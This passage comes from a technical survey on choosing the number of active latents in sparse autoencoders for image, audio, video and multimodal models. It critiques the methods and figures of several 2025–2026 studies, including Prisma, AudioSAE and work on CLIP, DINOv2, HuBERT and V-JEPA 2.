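The choice of SAE even affects whether the number of active latents rises or falls with depth. In the SAEs that covered patches and class tokens together, the class token had 40 active latents at layer 0 and 1,189 at layer 11, much as in the comparison with GPT-2. In the ReLU SAEs for class tokens alone, it had 935 at layer 0 and 386 at layer 11. The TopK SAEs are more informative because they hold L0 at 64. Their explained variance fell from 96% at layer 1 to 84% at layer 11, and the share of the dictionary in use rose from 5% to 98%. Both changes indicate that CLIP's class token becomes harder to describe with depth.

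### Four possible explanations

In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues offer four explanations for the gap between images and text:

- Images may simply be denser data than text.
- A patch may cover much more of an image than a token covers of a text.
- Patches and class tokens differ, and a class token may need many latents because it represents the whole picture.
- Researchers developed SAE training methods for text, and these may suit images badly.

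In the class-token results, TopK reduced L0 sharply without losing accuracy, even though it also came from work on language models. This supports an explanation based on training, but not quite the paper's, because the problem with the ReLU SAEs seems to be how they were tuned rather than a lack of methods made for images.

To explain differences between tokens, Joseph and colleagues point to the share of latents in use. In the ReLU SAEs for class tokens, this share rose from 4% at layer 0 to almost 100% at layer 11. In those for patches, it was close to 100% at most layers but only 56% at layer 11. They infer from this that information moves from the patches to the class token, and conclude that the best $k$ depends on the layer and the type of token. This may well be true, but it explains differences within an image model better than it explains the gap with text. Most of the high values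 in the table come from patches, which don't have to represent the whole picture.

Joseph and colleagues also suspect that $k = 64$ is too low for images. In their TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, they still found latents that responded to several unrelated things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed on artificial data that too low an L0 can cause this. But the Prisma paper doesn't report how many latents were affected or whether a higher $k$ fixed the problem, and an SAE can have such latents for other reasons.

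The class token's 64 latents kept the information CLIP needs for classification. When the researchers replaced the original class token with the TopK reconstruction, CLIP's classification loss fell slightly at layers 7 to 11. They suggest that the SAE may remove noise. This is not a demanding test, though, because the loss with the original activations was 6.762, not much better than the 6.908 from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes.

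Some evidence suggests that latents can be specific at a high L0 too. In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues amplified each of 12,000 latents from a ReLU SAE at CLIP's last layer and measured how the match between images and a list of 5,000 words changed. About 11% of the latents passed their threshold, which corresponds to an effect concentrated on roughly ten words or fewer. For example, a latent for dragons moved nearly all the probability to the word "dragon". Running the same test on SAEs with different values of $k$ would show whether a higher L0 makes such latents more common.

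### Counting per image

The explanation based on patch size comes with a calculation. ViT-B/32 processes about 50 tokens per image, and GPT-2 can process up to 1,024 tokens of text. In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues spread the active latents of one image over 1,024 tokens:

$$\frac{500 \times 50}{1{,}024} \approx 24$$

They give the result as 25, which is within GPT-2's range. They treat an SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, in a similar way. Gytis Daujotas had used this SAE to steer the pictures that the generator produced. By their count, 122,631 latents were active on its class token. They first divide this by the number of patches, which gives 479 per patch and implies 256 patches. They then convert from 256 patches to 1,024 tokens, which amounts to a single division:

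$$\frac{122{,}631}{1{,}024} \approx 120$$

Both calculations treat one image as equal to 1,024 tokens of text, or several hundred words. That number is GPT-2's maximum input length and has no basis in the nature of images or language. Using a language model that could read 100,000 tokens would lower the figure for CLIP to 0.25. If an image is instead treated as equal to a 20-token caption, with 50 active latents per token, the caption has 1,000 active latents and the image has 25,000, or 25 times as many.

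The Kandinsky calculation is flawed because it divides one token's active latents by 1,024 tokens and leaves out the patches. The same division gives about 1 active latent per token for CLIP's class token at layer 11, which had 1,189. An activation with 122,631 active latents has no sparse description, whatever the division gives.

### Tokens, images or bits

The token is the fair unit for choosing $k$. An SAE reconstructs one activation at a time, so dividing by the length of a text doesn't change how many latents it needs for an image patch.

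A count per image instead measures how much there is to describe in the whole picture. Summing L0 over tokens measures this poorly because it counts the same latent repeatedly. If a latent for blue sky is active on twenty patches, it adds twenty to the total. The number of distinct latents active anywhere in the image would be a better measure.

The total also depends on patch size. The same picture has four times as many patches when they are 16 pixels wide instead of 32. If L0 reflects the area that a patch covers, it should fall as patches get smaller. To test this, researchers could train the same SAE on two versions of CLIP that differ only in patch size and compare L0 at equal accuracy. Joseph and colleagues leave open how patch size relates to L0.

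However, L0 probably depends on more than what is inside the patch. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) studied patches in CLIP with unusually large activations. Earlier research had found these outliers mainly in uninformative areas such as backgrounds and linked them to information about the whole image. Ro and colleagues took two crops of the same picture, shifted by one patch, so that most patches in one had an exact copy in the other. They then compared the class token's attention to each shared patch. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the attention on outliers moved by an average of 5.4 patch widths between the two crops, compared with 2.5 for other patches.

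An outlier's position therefore depends heavily on its surroundings, and its activation may describe the whole scene even if the patch shows only a piece of wall. Joseph and colleagues attribute much of the spread in L0 between patches to such activations, so a patch's L0 is not a count of the things visible in it.

The number of active latents per bit depends on how the bits are counted. The raw pixel values of a patch 32 pixels wide take up 24,576 bits (1,024 pixels with three colours of 8 bits each). A GPT-2 token is one of 50,257 possibilities, so it takes about 16 bits. By this count, images have roughly a hundred times fewer active latents per bit than text. This makes text look too dense relative to images, because neighbouring pixels are often nearly the same and most of the patch's bits are redundant.

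Description length offers a better basis for comparing networks. When two networks have activations of the same size, and their SAEs have the same dictionary size and L0, describing a token takes about the same number of bits in both. A fair comparison then measures how much of the activations each SAE fails to reconstruct.

### The same recipe for images and text

For *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs that allow this comparison. Their main aim was to develop a method that replaces the encoder with a search for the best combination of latents for each activation. To test it, they also trained six existing SAE designs on two image models, CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, and two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. All four models have activations of 768 numbers. They trained each design with dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents and an L0 close to 32,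 64 or 128, training every combination three times.

The table gives the results for TopK SAEs with the largest dictionary. "Agreement" measures how similar the dictionaries from separate training runs are. It is the average cosine similarity between the directions of latents paired across two runs, so identical dictionaries score 1.

| Network | Explained variance, L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 | Agreement, L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
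|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 94% | 95% | 96% | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 | 96% | 97% | 98% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Small | 92% | 94% | 95% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 94% | 96% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

At equal L0 (the number of active latents per token), the SAEs for images were at least as accurate as those for text. For CLIP, 32 active latents explained 94% of the variance, while the language models needed 64. Identifying which 32 of 12,288 latents are active takes about 317 bits, and recording their strengths at 7 bits each takes another 224. With this total of about 541 bits per token, the SAEs left 4% to 6% of the variance unexplained in the image models and 8% in the language models.

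This small advantage for images depends on the SAE design. Choi and colleagues also tested matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, choosing each to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained. With the same dictionary size and an L0 of 32, it explained 98% of the variance for GPT-2 and 97% for Pythia, against 96% for DINOv2 and 94% for CLIP. Explained variance may also make the image results look better than they are, because outlier patches have large activations and count heavily in the total. The differences in either direction are only a few percentage points, and these results don't suggest that image patches need ten times as many latents as text to reach the same explained variance.

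The ReLU SAEs in the same study suggest that the original gap may be partly due to different L1 penalties. Choi and colleagues got an L0 near 32 with L1 coefficients of 0.00014 to 0.00016 for CLIP and 0.00012 to 0.00013 for GPT-2, so almost the same penalty produced almost the same L0. Most of the Prisma SAEs for CLIP used a coefficient of 0.00001 or less. Coefficients from different software are not strictly comparable, since their effect depends on how the software scales activations and errors. But the one patches-only SAE in Prisma with a coefficient of 0.0001 was also the one with an L0 of 89.

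Agreement between runs is more useful than accuracy for judging which L0 is best. It is close to the test that Nelson and colleagues proposed, and in the artificial data of Choi and colleagues, dictionaries that agreed more closely also tended to match the true features better (correlation 0.90).

On this measure, images and text differ. For both language models, TopK dictionaries of every size agreed best at an L0 of 32, the lowest value tested. For both image models, they agreed best at 32 with the smallest dictionary but at 64 with the two larger ones. This is the best evidence among these studies that the right L0 may be higher for images than for text, and it suggests a factor of about two. With only three values of L0 tested, the real peaks could be closer together or further apart.

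Training may account for part of even this difference. The image SAEs trained for about 10,000 steps (one pass through ImageNet in batches of 128 images), while the text SAEs trained for about 122,000 (500 million tokens in batches of 4,096). At an L0 of 32, enlarging the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents reduced agreement from 0.80 to 0.48 for CLIP, but only from 0.83 to 0.80 for GPT-2. Each latent in a large dictionary with a low L0 is active on few tokens, so the image SAEs may have needed longer training. The SAEs also used activations from different layers, the second-to-last for images and layer 9 of twelve for text.

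### Image SAEs with a low L0

Other recent SAEs for image models also have an L0 far below 300. Ro and colleagues used BatchTopK with an average of 30 active latents on the final layer of three CLIP models. Their dictionaries had 32 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. They fixed the number of active latents in advance, as Fel and colleagues did with DINOv3, so it doesn't show how many images require. It would be more useful to know whether the latents at such settings are any good.

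Ro and colleagues measured how far each SAE latent's activity moved across a picture when the crop shifted by one patch. Many latents stayed with the same visual content, while others moved unpredictably. Removing the stable latents made CLIP lose mainly fine spatial detail, while removing the unstable ones mainly affected information about the scene as a whole. An L0 of 30 was therefore enough for the SAEs to at least partly separate local from global information.

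The SAEs of Choi and colleagues also had recognizable latents at a low L0. Their TopK SAE for CLIP, with 3,072 latents and an L0 of 32, had a latent for golden retrievers. A latent in an SAE four times as large, with an L0 of 128, had almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.98). They also tested how well a single latent could pick out each category in six image collections, covering objects, scenes, food, textures and facial expressions. The average precision, where 1 is perfect, was 0.45 for the smaller SAE and 0.46 for the larger one, so raising L0 and dictionary size together barely improved precision on these categories.

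Their own method benefited more visibly from the larger setting. It had one latent for golden retrievers in the small dictionary and six related ones in the large dictionary, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Someone who wants to know which parts of a dog the model represents might prefer the higher L0, even if the lower one is enough to detect the dog. But because dictionary size and L0 rose together, the example doesn't show which produced the finer detail.

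Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, covered a wider range of settings, training SAEs on the class tokens of DINOv2 and CLIP with $k$ from 4 to 256 and dictionaries 8 to 32 times as large as the activation. Reconstruction improved with L0 much as it does in language models. They then trained simple classifiers on the latents and compared different strengths of the sparsity penalty. Classification stayed accurate over a wide range of penalties with DINOv2, but got worse with CLIP when the penalty left few latents active. The SAEs for both models learned from the same photographs, so this difference comes from the models and not from the modality.

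## Audio and video

Most published SAEs for audio and video models have between 32 and 100 active latents per token, close to the usual range for text. But most researchers working on audio and video chose a value in advance, so this similarity doesn't establish that images are the exception. Only a search over several values can show whether the best L0 for audio and video differs from that for text.

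### The search in AudioSAE

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) searched for a suitable L0 on two speech models, both with activations of 768 numbers. Whisper-small transcribes speech, with an encoder that turns sound into activations and a decoder that writes the text. HuBERT-base has only an encoder, which learned without transcripts by predicting labels for hidden stretches of a recording. Aparin and colleagues trained an SAE on each of the twelve encoder layers in each model, using about 2,800 hours of sound, roughly 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. At 50 frames a second, this comes to 500 million activations.

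They tried $k$ at 25, 50, 75, 100 and 200, with dictionaries 8 and 32 times the size of the activation. A higher $k$ gave a more accurate reconstruction, while dictionary size made little difference. They chose BatchTopK with $k = 50$ and 6,144 latents as the best compromise between accuracy, sparsity, memory and the number of dead latents.

The search shows that 50 is a reasonable setting, but not that a frame of sound contains about 50 features, since someone who needed better reconstruction could have chosen 100 from the same curve. Later work has nevertheless kept the value. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) used $k = 50$ for both Whisper small and Whisper large-v3, whose activations have 1,280 numbers.

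### Stability across training runs

To test whether separate training runs produce similar latents, Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs from different random starting points ("seeds") and compared when their latents were active. They counted a latent as matched if, for some latent in the other SAE, the frames on which both were active made up more than half of the frames on which either was active.

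The table gives the share of the 6,144 latents that found a match, measured on recordings of read speech.

| Layer | Two HuBERT SAEs with different seeds | One HuBERT SAE, halfway and at the end of training | HuBERT SAE and Whisper SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 29% | 41% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 48% | 59% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 70% | 82% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 51% | 71% | 2.9% |

According to the paper's summary, over half of the latents are consistent across seeds. For HuBERT, this is true at only two of the five layers listed, and at layer 12 it is true only for speech. The share at layer 12 fell to 30% on environmental sounds and 37% on music.

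The early layers may be unstable because training was too short. At layer 1, only a quarter of the latents from halfway through training still had a match at the end of the same run. An unsuitable L0 could also cause instability. Aparin and colleagues searched over five values of $k$ but report stability only for $k = 50$. Repeating the comparison at the other values would help to tell the two causes apart. Without it, their results can't show which L0 gives the most stable dictionary, whereas Choi and colleagues' comparison of image and text SAEs did show this for three values.

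HuBERT and Whisper share very few latents. At layer 12, where half of HuBERT's latents reappeared with a new seed, only 3% had a counterpart in Whisper. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data and objectives. The measure is strict for brief sounds, though. If two latents are each active for two frames but one starts a frame later, they share one frame out of three and don't count as a match. Even so, two networks can evidently divide the same recording into very different latents, so there is little reason to expect a single correct L0 for audio.

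### How widely a concept spreads over the dictionary

Aparin and colleagues also measured how many latents carry information about a vowel. They used recordings of five speakers saying the letters of the English alphabet and ranked HuBERT's latents by how well each one distinguished the letter "A" from other vowels. They then removed latents in that order and trained a new classifier on the remaining ones each time.

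Removing 1,152 latents, or 19% of the dictionary, almost entirely erased "A". The classifier continued to recognize the other vowels until more than 27% of the latents were removed. The paper's summary combines these figures and gives 19–27% as the share of latents that must be removed to erase a concept, but only the 19% figure measures the erasure of "A".

For comparison, Aparin and colleagues cite work that erased concepts such as gender or occupation from language models by removing tens of latents. They conclude that speech models store concepts more redundantly and spread them more widely than language models do.

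The size of this difference is uncertain because the speech figure depends on the classifier. The main experiment used one with no penalty on large weights, so it could use any trace of the vowel that remained. With a standard penalty, removing 160 to 400 latents (3–6% of the dictionary) was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the unpenalized classifier because a penalized one may miss information that is still there. However, they report that the unpenalized classifier was numerically unstable because there were more latents than training recordings. A fair comparison with text would use the same kind of classifier on both.

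Recognizing a concept takes far fewer latents than erasing it. One or two were enough to tell one vowel from the others. Changing a behaviour takes more latents than recognizing a concept but fewer than erasing one. For example, Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain only noise or music. Adjusting 100 latents cut the rate of these errors from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%.

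None of these counts is an L0. They describe how many latents in the whole dictionary relate to a concept, whereas L0 describes how many are active on one frame. Suppose that an SAE had a separate latent for the vowel "A" in each of a thousand voices. Erasing the vowel would mean removing a thousand latents, but any one frame would need only one of them. In the actual SAE, an average latent is active on 50 / 6,144, or 0.8%, of frames. If the 1,152 latents were typical in this respect, the number active on an average frame would be

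$$1{,}152 \times \frac{50}{6{,}144} \approx 9.4$$

A concept that spreads over a fifth of the dictionary can therefore still be represented with an L0 of 50, so the wide spread is not a reason to raise $k$.

The spread more likely comes from latents for "A" responding to different speakers, or to different moments within the sound, than from duplicate latents. Aparin and colleagues looked for latents that were active on mostly the same frames as another latent in the same SAE, and found only 219 at HuBERT's last layer, or 4% of the dictionary. The share was higher in published SAEs for the language model Gemma 2, at between 17% and 48% depending on the layer.

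Another of their tests shows how L0 can affect a score. They labelled latents with the phoneme (basic speech sound) they were usually active on, and counted a frame as correct if at least one active latent had the right label. Accuracy was 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. But with about 50 latents active on each frame, one may have the right label by luck, and raising $k$ would make this more likely, so the score is unsuitable for choosing L0.

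### EnCodec and other compressed representations

Aparin and colleagues also trained an SAE on EnCodec, but left it out of their analysis because its latent space "was not sufficiently sparse". EnCodec is a neural codec that compresses sound into a compact code, which a decoder can turn back into a waveform.

This judgement was based on the number of latents in use, not L0. The number of latents that were ever active was about the same as the number of dimensions in EnCodec's activations, which is 128 in the 24 kHz version. With $k = 50$, 128 live latents would each be active on 39% of frames on average. Such an SAE has learned little more than a new set of axes for the same space. The SAEs for HuBERT and Whisper had at least twice as many live latents as dimensions. Aparin and colleagues used no extra loss term to revive dead latents, which may have reduced the number of live latents for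 EnCodec, but they also used none for the other two models.

Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence on L0 in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the compressed latent spaces of two codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and the music generator DiffRhythm. They tried five penalty strengths and dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents. The share of inactive latents ranged from 55% to 95% for EnCodec, from 65% to 98% for DiffRhythm, and from 99.3% to 99.9% for WavTokenizer.

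These percentages can represent large counts. Even if the sparsest EnCodec result came from the smallest dictionary, about 100 latents were active per frame to describe activations of about 128 numbers. For WavTokenizer, the count was at most about 115 and may have been as low as 2.

Compression therefore doesn't in itself prevent a sparse description. One difference is that WavTokenizer represents each frame by one entry from a single list, while EnCodec adds up entries from several lists, each correcting the error left by the ones before. WavTokenizer can therefore produce only a limited number of vectors, which an SAE can describe with few latents.

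Another possible reason is that EnCodec must record properties that every frame has, such as loudness, to rebuild the waveform. A latent for such a property would rarely be off. Paek and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read loudness from the EnCodec latents with 56–63% accuracy, compared with 17–49% for the other two representations. HuBERT and Whisper don't need to rebuild the sound, so they can discard much of this detail. Classical work on sparse coding found that natural sounds have sparse descriptions, which also suggests that the obstacle is how EnCodec encodes sound.

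In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared versions of EnCodec that compress sound to different degrees. They averaged the codec's output over each recording, trained TopK SAEs on the resulting vectors, and used the latents to distinguish American from British accents. The original vectors gave F1 scores of about 80 or 81 out of 100 for every version. With only 7 active latents, the score dropped by 7 to 10 points at 1.5 kilobits per second, 16 to 20 points at 6 kilobits, and 16 to 23 points at 12 kilobits. The vectors and SAEs were the same size at each bitrate, so this is good evidence that a codec that keeps more detail about the sound is harder to describe with few latents.

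Their comparison of EnCodec with other codecs is less convincing. They set $k$ to a fixed share of each codec's dimensions, from 5% to 50%. At 5%, EnCodec had 7 active latents, while DAC, which has 1,024 dimensions, had 52. EnCodec at 6 kilobits lost more accuracy than DAC at this setting, and Wang and colleagues describe it as less interpretable, though they acknowledge that the small absolute $k$ may have put it at a disadvantage. By 25%, the losses had shrunk towards zero for every codec. EnCodec had only 32 active latents at that setting, whereas DAC had lost 3 to 9 points with 52, so EnCodec may need fewer active latents than DAC for this task.

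Averaging over whole recordings also makes these values of $k$ hard to compare with those for single frames. A follow-up with the same main title, *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), trains its SAEs on single frames instead.

### Speech and text in one network

Comparisons between modalities usually involve different networks. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing text and speech within a single language model, that of CosyVoice3, which reads text and then generates speech as 40-millisecond tokens. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on several of its layers, with 16,384 latents and $k$ set to 50, and measured explained variance separately for text and speech.

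In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed both speech and text almost perfectly, explaining 99.2% of the variance for speech and 98.6% for text at layer 4. Text was then ahead by 6.5 percentage points at layer 16 and by 8 points at layer 20, where the SAE explained 82% of the variance overall. In the last layer, the gap shrank to 1.5 points.

At layer 20, speech seems to need more active latents than text to reach the same accuracy. The dictionary had enough latents for speech, since 74% of its latents responded mainly to speech tokens. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that speech is harder to compress because its tokens come from a larger and less predictable vocabulary.

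The network's task may also explain the gap. CosyVoice3 only reads the text but has to generate the speech, so in the later layers a speech token's activation probably also encodes which sound should come next. The gap changes too much with depth to depend only on the data.

BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per token, so speech tokens may have had more than 50 and text tokens fewer, or the reverse. The paper doesn't report L0 separately for speech and text. Training SAEs at several values of $k$ would show how many more latents speech needs to match the accuracy for text.

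### Music

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, trained TopK SAEs on two sizes of MusicGen, a model that generates music. They took $k$ values of 32 and 100 from earlier work in other fields, and used dictionaries 4 and 32 times as large as the activation. For each combination, they counted the latents active in at least 1% but no more than 25% of music clips, on the grounds that rarer or more common ones would be hard to interpret.

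Across both models and all layers and dictionary sizes, 4,142 latents passed this filter at $k = 100$ and 555 at $k = 32$. Singh and colleagues take this as a possible sign that many musical features occur together. But more than half of the latents at $k = 100$ came from one SAE, on an early layer of the larger model. With the large dictionary at layer 36 of that model, the counts were almost the same, at 131 and 135.

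The filter also doesn't measure how good a latent is. The steering experiment is more useful for that. Singh and colleagues strengthened one latent at a time while the larger MusicGen generated a simple melody, then used an audio model to check whether the result sounded more like the clips on which that latent was most active. In the three layers tested, 24% of the latents passed at $k = 100$ and 28% at $k = 32$. The higher $k$ yielded more usable latents in total, but the average latent was no easier to steer with. Two values of $k$ are too few to find the best L0 for music.

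### Why latents flicker in video

Video, unlike single images, requires latents to be consistent over time. If a hand stays in view for several frames, a latent for hands should stay active throughout. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) tested whether ordinary SAEs meet this requirement.

They used two networks whose activations have 768 numbers. DINOv2 is an image model, so it processed each of 16 frames as a separate picture, cut into 256 patches. VideoMAE was trained on video, and each of its tokens spans more than one frame. For each network, they trained TopK SAEs with 6,144 latents on 10,000 short clips, mostly of people handling objects. They set $k = 64$, following Gao and colleagues' work on language models, and tried no other value.

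The correlation between activity in one frame and the next measures steadiness. For DINOv2, it averaged 0.435 for the original activations and 0.277 for the SAE's latents, a drop of 36%. For example, a latent for a hand pushing an object might be active in the third frame, turn off in the fourth and turn back on in the sixth.

Dokme and Vishwanath blame the way TopK selects latents. It ranks each token's scores separately, without reference to the previous frame. Suppose that $k = 1$ and two latents score 1.00 and 0.99. If the scores become 0.99 and 1.00 in the next frame, the activation has hardly changed, but the description has switched entirely from one latent to the other. With $k = 64$, the strongest latents usually stay selected, while those near the cutoff change.

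Some loss of correlation would probably occur even if latents didn't compete for places. If a normally distributed quantity has a correlation of 0.435 from one frame to the next, a record of only whether it is in its top 1% of values has a correlation of about 0.09, because a small dip is enough to take it out of the top 1%. The average latent in these SAEs is active on about 1% of tokens. A sparse description will therefore tend to look less steady than the activations it describes, whichever rule selects the latents. The fall from 0.435 to 0.277 shows that latents flicker, but not how much of the flicker is due to TopK.

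An experiment with gentler selection rules was inconclusive. Dokme and Vishwanath tried two functions that reduce weak latents to zero gradually instead of cutting them off at a fixed rank. The highest L0 they reached was about 20, well below 64, and the reconstruction was worse than returning the average activation. The experiment changed both the selection rule and L0, so their effects can't be separated. A cleaner test would keep TopK and vary $k$ to see whether latents flicker less when more of them can be active.

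Smoothing the latents over time after training didn't help either. The best version raised the correlation only from 0.277 to 0.280, while accuracy at recognizing actions fell from 19.1% to 7.1%.

Changing the training worked better. Dokme and Vishwanath added a loss term that rewards the SAE for describing a patch similarly in consecutive frames and differently from other patches. They combined it with a design in which a fifth of the dictionary also has to reconstruct the activation on its own. This raised the correlation to 0.462, slightly above that of the original activations, and improved action recognition to 20.0%, but explained variance dropped from 45% to 28%. All of these SAEs had an L0 of 64, so L0 alone doesn't determine how steady a description is.

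*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead selects latents for a whole frame at a time, using SAEs for models that generate video from text. The SAEs score each latent by its strongest response anywhere in the frame, keep the $K$ highest-scoring latents and switch off the rest in every patch. A penalty also discourages sudden changes between frames in the latents that describe the background. Because $K$ limits the number of different latents per frame, it isn't comparable with a $k$ that applies to each patch.

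### Explained variance and interpretability across networks

In the video study, the standard SAE for DINOv2 explained only 45% of the variance. Choi and colleagues' SAEs for the same model, also with an L0 of 64, explained 97% on still images. Motion is very unlikely to explain the gap, because DINOv2 processes each video frame separately. The two studies used different layers, images and dictionary sizes, any of which may have contributed.

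Explained variance also depends on the unit of measurement. In a separate test, Dokme and Vishwanath reported an explained variance of 91% after averaging over each clip, which removes much of the detail in individual patches. An explained variance of 45% is therefore weak evidence that video needs a higher L0.

Interpretability scores can be just as misleading. Dokme and Vishwanath used a monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the clips that activate a latent most strongly. When similarity was measured using the network under study, as is usual, VideoMAE's latents scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36, which would suggest that VideoMAE's are far more interpretable.

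They then repeated the measurement using CLIP to measure similarity for both networks, and both scored about 0.68. The original gap was largely due to differences in how the two networks measure similarity. If a network gives nearly all clips similar activations, even a latent that responds to unrelated clips will score highly.

The equal scores don't prove that the latents are equally interpretable. Every SAE in the comparison scored between 0.66 and 0.69 with CLIP, including those trained with different losses. Without a score for randomly chosen clips, it is hard to tell whether the measure can distinguish good latents from bad ones. Using such a score to compare the best L0 for two modalities would require a shared judge and a random baseline.

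### Active latents per token and per clip

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) studied V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting its own representation of hidden parts of a clip. The eight-second clips came from cameras worn by people doing everyday tasks. V-JEPA 2 turned each clip into 8,192 tokens, each with an activation of 1,024 numbers. Tjitrahardja trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 32$, and did not report trying other values of $k$. The SAE explained 71% of the variance.

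Although only 32 latents were active on each token, an average of 1,162 different latents were active at some point in a clip. That is 0.2% of the dictionary per token but 7.1% per clip, so the same SAE can look very sparse or only moderately sparse. The total number of activations in a clip, counting repeats, is

$$8{,}192 \times 32 = 262{,}144$$

The 1,162 latents were therefore active on about 226 tokens each, on average. If every token activated 32 latents at random, nearly the whole dictionary would appear in each clip. The much lower count of 1,162 shows that tokens from the same clip share many latents. These latents may not stay active from one token to the next, since a latent can switch on and off repeatedly and still be active on 226 tokens.

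The same difference arises in audio. In AudioSAE, most latents were active on fewer than 10% of frames, but some were active at least once in every recording. The number of activations per second also depends on the token rate. With 50 active latents per token, HuBERT has 2,500 activations per second of audio and CosyVoice3 has 1,250, because each CosyVoice3 token covers twice as much time.

The V-JEPA 2 latents kept useful information at this L0. Tjitrahardja trained classifiers to tell whether an object changes state during a clip, for example by being cut. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier using latents scored 0.751, against 0.702 for one using the original activations. But the classifier using latents had sixteen times as many inputs and a different training procedure, so sparsity may not explain its higher score. Tjitrahardja also examined the ten latents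 whose activity rose most around the moment of change, and found a recurring visual pattern for five of them. One responded when a hand moved an object or shifted its grip on it.

### Searches and preset values

The table shows how each study arrived at its L0.

| Study | Networks | Active latents per input | How the researchers chose L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper-small, HuBERT-base | 50 | Search over five values from 25 to 200 |
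| Paek and colleagues | EnCodec, WavTokenizer, DiffRhythm | Varies with the penalty | Search over five penalties |
| Wang and colleagues | Four audio codecs | 7 to 512 | Comparison of four preset shares of the dimensions |
| Singh and colleagues | MusicGen small and large | 32 or 100 | Comparison of two preset values |
| Koriagin and colleagues | CosyVoice3 | 50 | Preset |
| Dokme and Vishwanath | DINOv2, VideoMAE | 64 | Preset |
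| Tjitrahardja | V-JEPA 2 | 32 | Preset |

Neither video study that reports an L0 compared different values, so their L0s may resemble those for text only because the settings were borrowed. Of the five audio studies in the table, all but the one on CosyVoice3 varied L0. They judged the results mainly by reconstruction, accent recognition, the number of usable latents, or how accurately a simple classifier could read pitch, loudness and timbre from the latents. Paek and colleagues found that the accuracy for pitch stayed about the same at every level of sparsity, so even a test against a known property of the sound may not identify a best L0. Repeating AudioSAE's comparison of seeds at all five values of $k$ would be another way to look for a best L0.

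## Images and text inside the same model

Comparing an image model with a separate language model, such as CLIP with GPT-2, changes the architecture, training and SAE along with the data. A multimodal language model removes most of these differences. Its image encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, an adapter converts these into the format of the language model's tokens, and the language model processes image and text tokens together. At any layer, the activation vectors for both kinds of token have the same number of dimensions, so a single SAE can describe both. If image tokens then activate more latents than text tokens, the difference can't come from the layer or the SAE, which are the same for both.

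Koriagin and colleagues compared speech and text in this way, but their model had to generate speech. The models in this section take images as input but don't generate them, so an image token's activation doesn't need to encode a prediction of the next patch. This makes them the best available test of whether images need a higher L0 (more active latents per token) than text. The test still isn't neutral, because the language model, and usually the SAE, was trained on text first.

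### A text dictionary applied to image tokens

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, joined CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model. They kept both networks frozen and trained only a linear adapter between them, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. Since the language model never changed, the adapter had to express each image in a form that the model could already use. Each image became 256 tokens, placed before the text.

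Because the language model was frozen, Venhoff and colleagues could use existing SAEs that other researchers had trained on the text activations of Gemma 2 2B. They applied these SAEs at every layer to image tokens, the text tokens that followed them, and tokens from comparable text-only inputs. They measured the squared reconstruction error and the active fraction, also called the mean feature density (L0 divided by dictionary size).

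In the early layers, image tokens had a higher active fraction and a larger reconstruction error than text tokens. The two converged on both measures at around layer 18 of 26.

In a third measurement, Venhoff and colleagues tested whether the active latents were related to the picture. For each of 1,000 pictures, they found the three latents that responded most strongly to any image token, excluding latents that were active on many inputs. They then asked GPT-4o whether at least one of the three latents' descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. The share of pictures with a match rose steeply in the same middle-to-late layers.

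### More features or a poor fit

In the early layers, the SAE activates more latents on image tokens than on text tokens but reconstructs the image tokens worse. This is what one would expect if the image activations pointed in directions that the dictionary doesn't cover. If image tokens simply contained more of the dictionary's features, the SAE would still reconstruct them well.

The SAEs for Gemma use JumpReLU, which activates every latent whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, so a poor fit can produce a high count. Take a vector that points in a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and so contains no feature at all. Its overlap with a typical latent is about 1/48 of its length. Suppose that every threshold is three times that size. By chance, about 0.135% of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384 will exceed it:

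$$16{,}384 \times 0.00135 \approx 22$$

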